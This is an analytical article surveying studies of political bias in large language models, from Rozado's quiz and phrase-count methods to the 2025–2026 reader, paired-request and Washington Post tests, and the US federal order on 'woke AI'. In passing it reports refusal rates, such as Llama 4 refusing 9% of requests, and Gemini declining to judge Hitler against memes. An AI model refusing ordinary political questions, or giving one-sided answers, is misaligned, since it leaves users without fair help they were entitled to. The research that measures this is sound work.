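Rozado (2024) used requests of that kind in *The Politics of AI*, which the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right British think tank, published on 28 October. He asked 24 models for policy recommendations for the European Union, making 30 requests per model on each of 20 topics (14,400 in all), and did the same for the United Kingdom. He also asked about political ideologies, and about the six biggest parties and the national leaders who held office between 2000 and 2022 in each of Europe's 15 most populous countries. An OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, rated the political lean of the recommendations and the sentiment of the other texts.

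More than 80% of the recommendations for both the EU and the UK were rated left-leaning. Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* gives examples of the language behind the ratings. On housing, the conversational models often wrote of "social housing" and "rent control", while RightWingGPT wrote of developers and supply. The conversational models' most frequent terms on energy did not include "nuclear energy", and their most frequent terms on civil rights included "hate speech" but not "free speech".

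The sentiment scores run from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject | Conversational models, left | Conversational models, right | Base models, left | Base models, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders | +0.48 | +0.36 | not given | not given |
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Extreme ideologies | +0.06 | −0.77 | −0.18 | −0.46 |

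The main claim was that 23 of the 24 models leaned left in almost every category, and the exception was designed to lean right. The results for political leaders fit this claim least well, because the average gap between left and right was small and Rozado found no consistent pattern across countries. The gap for parties was much larger, but part of it may come from radical-right parties, which are among the six biggest in several of these countries. The models wrote about the far right in strongly negative terms, so a few such parties could lower the average for the whole right.

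Equal sentiment is not obviously a fair standard, either, because an accurate account of a leader convicted of corruption will read as negative whatever the leader's party. The policy recommendations have a different problem. A reader commented on Rozado's post that people who want the state to do less seldom write lists of things for it to do. Asking for recommendations may therefore lead a model to imitate the writing of campaign groups and academics. RightWingGPT's pro-market proposals show that the format allows right-wing answers, but not that it is neutral for a model that wasn't trained to lean right.

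### Four measures in one study

In January 2025, the Manhattan Institute published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, in which Rozado extended this approach to the United States. He tested 20 conversational models, six base models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT. He used four methods and combined them because he thought any single method was open to criticism.

The first measure compares the models' vocabulary with that of the US Congress. It adapts a 2010 study of newspapers, which found that left-leaning outlets tended to write "estate tax" where right-leaning ones wrote "death tax". Rozado took the remarks of members of Congress from 2010 to 2022 and counted every two-word phrase. A chi-squared statistic then picked out the phrases that one party used much more than the other:

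χ² = (r·d′ − d·r′)² / [(r + d)(r + r′)(d + d′)(r′ + d′)]

Here *r* and *d* are how many times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *r*′ and *d*′ are their totals for all other phrases. The statistic is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech, and it grows as the shares diverge. He dropped phrases that were rare in the *New York Times*, along with the 100 most common ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each party. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones included "southern border" and "job creators".

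Each model then wrote 810 policy recommendations (30 on each of 27 topics) and 4,350 comments on public figures (15 on each of 290 people). To compare this text with the speech of each party, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two frequency distributions are. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

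The sum runs over all the phrases. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no phrases in common. The model's score is the difference between its distances from the two parties:

Score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's text is closer to the Democrats'. Suppose there were only two phrases, "gun violence" and "southern border", and Democrats used them in a ratio of 80 to 20 and Republicans 20 to 80. A model that used them 60 to 40 would be 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, for a score of −0.09.

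To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets by AllSides, a company that classifies media bias. Rozado got similar results for the models with two other measures of distance.

All 20 conversational models scored closer to the Democrats. The check on news outlets shows that the method can rank texts from left to right roughly correctly, but it doesn't show that a neutral LLM would score zero. Even RightWingGPT scored only slightly on the Republican side. Rozado suggested that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a politically neutral model would score below zero. The prompts may also have contributed, because "voting rights" was both a topic and a Democratic phrase, and a model can hardly discuss the topic without using the phrase.

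For the second measure, gpt-4o-mini rated each policy recommendation as left-leaning (−1), centrist (0) or right-leaning (+1). Every conversational model's recommendations were mostly left-leaning. For the third, gpt-4o-mini rated sentiment towards the 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and foreign leaders. The conversational models tended to write more positively about those on the left. The fourth measure returned to forced choice, with ten runs each of the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test. The conversational models again averaged left of centre on both the economic and social axes.

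### What the ranking measures

The four measures use different units, so Rozado converted each into z-scores before averaging them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is a model's score on one measure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores on it. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased conversational model, followed by Grok and Mistral 7B. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked last, just behind Gemini 1.5 Pro.

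A z-score gives a model's position relative to the other models, not its distance from neutrality. If the average on a measure is −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a model at −0.5 gets a z-score of +1 but still leans well to the left. Rozado says even the top-ranked models leaned moderately left. He also acknowledges that a different mix of methods might rank the models differently. Averaging gives the four measures equal weight, although three draw on the same body of text and two of those three use the same rater.

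The ranking may partly reflect how capable the models are. Among the open models, smaller versions always rank as less biased than larger ones. Gemma 2B is 1st and Gemma 7B is 16th, and the three sizes of Llama 2 are 4th, 9th and 11th, from smallest to largest. Weaker models may write less coherent text, which would pull their scores towards the centre. Anthropic's Claude 3 models do not fit this pattern, since the large Opus ranks 8th and the small Haiku 13th.

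Using gpt-4o-mini as the rater is a more serious weakness. GPT-4o, the larger version, came 17th of the 20 in the study's own results, so the rater probably leans left too. A left-leaning rater might see left-wing proposals as centrist, which would understate the lean, or read neutral descriptions of left-wing politicians as praise, which would overstate it. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) shows that models do make the second kind of error. It put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences and had seven models rate the sentiment towards the person named. The same sentence was rated more positively when it named a politician on the left and more negatively when it named one on the far right.

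Rozado defended automated rating in the European study by citing evidence that LLMs label text about as well as people do. In 2024 he had compared automated ratings of the quiz answers with his own, but he reports no such comparison for gpt-4o-mini's ratings in the European study. He published all the texts and ratings, so others can make the comparison. Counting phrases requires no rater and also put every conversational model on the left, so the rater's bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

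Rozado's free-text results are compatible with Röttger's, whose two models moved to the right on economic statements when they wrote freely. Röttger's team measured a change from the same models' quiz answers, while Rozado measured distance from an assumed centre, so a model could move right when it writes and still be left of centre. The tasks also differed, since Röttger's team asked for opinions on Compass statements and Rozado mostly asked for proposals and facts. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* recommends "local" claims for this reason, meaning claims about a model's output in one kind of use. Rozado's evidence supports such a claim for policy recommendations, and a weaker one for descriptions of politicians.

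### Base models and the source of the lean

The six base models leaned slightly left on the three free-text measures but scored near the centre on the quizzes, as they had in 2024. Rozado had started each quiz prompt with a few neutral questions and answers as examples to get better answers, but he thinks noise from incoherent answers may still have hidden the lean. All six base models leaned less overall than any of the conversational models.

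Noise can hide a political lean, but it should not create one in the same direction on three measures. A measure whose zero point is not politically neutral could create a false lean, and both the phrase count and the ratings by gpt-4o-mini may have this problem. Because the measured lean is so mild, even a small error of this kind would matter, so the evidence that base models lean left is much weaker than the evidence that conversational models do.

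Rozado leaves open where the base models' lean comes from, if it is real. The obvious source is the raw training text. He had earlier suspected news media and universities, and he now adds Wikipedia, citing research that found a left-leaning slant in it. But judging by the open models whose training data is known, encyclopedia articles, news and academic papers make up only a small part of the text, alongside blogs, social media and much else. The relevant figure is their share of the *political* text, which companies with closed models do not disclose.

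Rozado offers the same two explanations as in 2024 for the stronger lean in conversational models. The later training may unintentionally add to the slant, or it may be neutral and only make an existing lean measurable. He adds that the training could increase the slant if human raters judge answers by what they believe their employer wants.

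## Tests of newer models and the policy debate, 2025 to 2026

Rozado kept giving quizzes to new models. In January 2025 he compared OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the older GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. A day later he reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had political preferences similar to those of American ones. In April he gave four quizzes to the leading models, which still scored left of centre. Grok 3 was nearer the centre than the rest, most visibly when he averaged the four quizzes. In January 2026 he examined how models choose between people. According to the Manhattan Institute's *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (2026), models chose women slightly more often than men for benefits such as promotion, mostly showed no significant ethnic bias, and tended to favour whichever candidate the prompt listed first.

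Other teams tested newer models without quizzes. Three of these tests each used a different idea of neutrality, and their results differ on which models are the most slanted.

### Americans as judges

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, shares Röttger's doubts about quizzes. He worked with Justin Grimmer, also at Stanford, and Sean Westwood, who directs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American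 partisans view LLMs* (2025). In this test, an answer is neutral if readers see no slant in it.

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that when the team later repeated the test with models released by late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning.

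Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most companies' models. Republicans saw more of it, which might reflect distrust of technology companies, but Democrats had no partisan reason to complain about a left-wing slant. Their agreement is good evidence that ordinary readers can see the lean and that it does not depend on how a quiz assigns points.

When the team told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more. These answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", so some of the improvement may have come from a cautious tone. Hall accepts that readers can see slant in a correct answer and none in a wrong one.

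### Requests from both sides

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair covers the same subject, such as healthcare, with one request from a left-leaning perspective and one from a right-leaning perspective. A model is even-handed if it helps both users equally well. It would get a low score for giving one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

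Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. It also measured how often models acknowledged the opposing view and how often they refused to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

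Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, and that LLMs' ratings of political slant often differ from those of real Americans. Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection by using GPT-5 as a second grader. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, and the overall scores they gave the models correlated at 0.86. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer called the issue complex but did not do what was asked. The second grader makes it less likely that Claude's grades were biased towards Anthropic, but does not show whether Americans would agree with the ratings, because both graders are LLMs.

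A bigger problem for the comparison is that Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions) that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic says such prompts can change the results appreciably, so Claude's five- or six-point advantage over GPT-5 is weak evidence that the underlying model is fairer.

Most of the requests also come from users who want help with one side's case. A model that argued equally well for either side on request could score highly and still favour the left when asked an open question.

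### The *Washington Post* test and its critics

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots with open questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study, limiting each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, and treated "both" as the balanced result.

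GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed replacing the electoral college with a popular vote, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a figure of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

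OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. A critic on the forum LessWrong tested that objection in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* by rerunning the experiment on two models and removing its restrictions. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at each step:

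| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One fringe question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. A plain "no" counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably give the same answer. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and its answer counted as balanced.

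The critic also suspects that the instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have affected the results, because the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT gives a one-sided answer in normal use. With more room, GPT-5.5 usually covered both sides, but it still tended to favour the left. The critic also used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to score which side each answer favoured. They scored 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as favouring the left at least slightly. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. The scoring models came from the same two companies as the models they scored, although the critic checked samples by hand.

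### Why the rankings differ

| Developer | Readers' ratings, 2025 | Even-handedness with paired requests, 2025 | Short answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 89% | 80% left only |
| Google | Least slanted | 97% | 93% both sides |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 96% | More often left only than right only |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | Not tested | 70% left only |
| Anthropic | Not given | 94% and 95% | 43% left only |

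Google's models did better than OpenAI's in all three tests, but two Gemini 1.5 models had come last in Rozado's four-measure ranking. Grok's results varied even more. It was near the centre in Rozado's work and near the top in Anthropic's test, but Hall's readers placed it furthest left.

The results differ partly because the tests covered different versions, such as Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1, but also because the tests reward different behaviour. Suppose a model argues for abolition when a user asks whether to keep the death penalty, but writes an equally good case for either side on request. It would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the *Post*'s. Another model might always describe both sides but choose abolition when a quiz forces it to pick. The *Post* would call it balanced, while the quiz would place it on the left. All these results could be correct, because they measure different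 behaviours.

In 2025, readers found DeepSeek's models nearly neutral, but a newer DeepSeek model gave mostly left-leaning arguments when the *Post* asked the same questions. The answers in the *Post*'s test were also shorter, and a reporter counted the arguments in them, whereas the earlier study had asked the public for an overall impression.

The widest split came in October 2026, when the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. These percentages exclude refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) counts 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok, out of 1,437 responses each. The companies' chat apps declined to answer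 the same question.

Ordinary users are unlikely to see anything so blunt. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about the midterms, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. This result fits Röttger's objection to forced answers.

### Rozado's proposals

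Rozado worries more about many systems leaning the same way politically than about any single answer. In his January 2025 report, he argues that this could narrow the range of views in society and divide people who trust AI from people who see it as a tool of manipulation. He adds that a lean would matter more once models act on users' behalf as well as answer questions.

His main recommendation is still that models should be accurate on empirical questions and neutral on normative ones, though he now limits the neutrality to "lawful normative issues". He also wants companies to disclose their training data and design choices, and to publish measurements of their models' bias. He suggests that regulators could stop companies from advertising a model as impartial without evidence, and that governments and other buyers could require transparency and efforts to reduce bias before they buy a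 system. He wants independent organisations to monitor models continuously because he does not think developers should be left to police themselves.

In February 2024 Rozado made a case for customisable AI as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all" systems, and his DepolarizingGPT project offered users answers from several political positions. If people could choose a model's outlook, they would not have to agree on a neutral default. But in his 2025 report he warns that people might choose models that confirm what they already believe, which could deepen polarisation.

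The Algorithms+Elections Project tested a milder kind of customisation that happens automatically. Its participants asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small and the analysis is preliminary, but it is in the direction Rozado feared. Hall's surveys suggest that people may not want this shift, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as better than slanted ones.

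Rozado's publishers, the Manhattan Institute and the Centre for Policy Studies, are both centre-right think tanks, and a finding that AI leans left suits them. That is a reason to check his work, and his public data make it possible to do so. The Dartmouth and Stanford team used an almost entirely different method and also found a left lean.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies to the LLMs that federal agencies buy and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan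 judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for other agencies, then drafted a standard contract clause. It revised the draft and gave contractors until 3 August 2026 to comment, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had serious objections, some of them to the unbiased AI principles themselves.

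The GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which changes purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it incorporated some of the public comments. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some of the earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

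Like Rozado's proposals, the order separates facts from values and uses government purchasing as leverage. He had published the proposals six months earlier, and the Manhattan Institute's *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025) promoted them by linking them to the administration's AI plans. Neither the timing nor the promotion shows that he influenced the order.

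### Disputes over neutrality

The middle of a quiz may not match the middle of public opinion, which varies between countries and over time. Single-payer health care is a left-wing cause in the United States, but conservatives in many other countries accept public health care. Instead of relying on a quiz's midpoint, the Dartmouth and Stanford test uses readers' judgments, and Rozado's phrase counts compare models with members of Congress. Both methods still depend on American politics, so they can support the claim that a model leans left for an American audience but cannot establish a neutral point for the whole world.

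Some scholars go further and argue that no position is neutral. According to Schaul, they believe middle-ground positions tend to benefit the stronger side. If so, Gemini's habit of presenting both sides is political too. Hall concedes that a neutral stance may favour the status quo and sees "no clean solution". He advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on and to be neutral about the rest. This would leave companies with a good deal of power, but users could at least see and dispute an explicit list of values.

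Rozado's rule is as hard to apply to tariffs as to the quiz item on free trade. Evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm is relevant to whether a government should impose them, and a model that reports it may now seem left-leaning in the United States. The LessWrong critic thinks deference to expert consensus explains part of the measured lean. Such deference cannot easily explain the whole lean, which also appears on questions about values, such as the death penalty. A sensible answer on tariffs would state the evidence plainly and then explain which goals might lead someone to support tariffs anyway.

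Too much balance can also produce absurd answers. In February 2024, when asked whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, Gemini did not pick either. Hall uses the case to argue that models should take a clear position when the evidence is overwhelming, and that developers should document when their models take a position and when they stay neutral. Rozado allows justified exceptions to neutrality, which would cover such a case.

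The federal order also lets the government define neutrality, and a government could use that definition to promote its own views. The order names DEI as an example of dogma but gives no right-wing equivalent. Hall notes that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to keep the policy from becoming censorship. Defenders can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that companies remain free to sell other models to the public. That reply is weaker if it is cheaper for companies to build one model that satisfies the government and sell it to everyone.

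There is little evidence yet of such an effect. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that seven chatbots were given political quizzes and that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. But the tests included Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so they probably came too early to detect any effect of the October 2026 contract terms. Independent monitoring of the kind Rozado proposes could detect a shift in either direction, as long as the monitors do not rely on the government or the developers to define neutrality.
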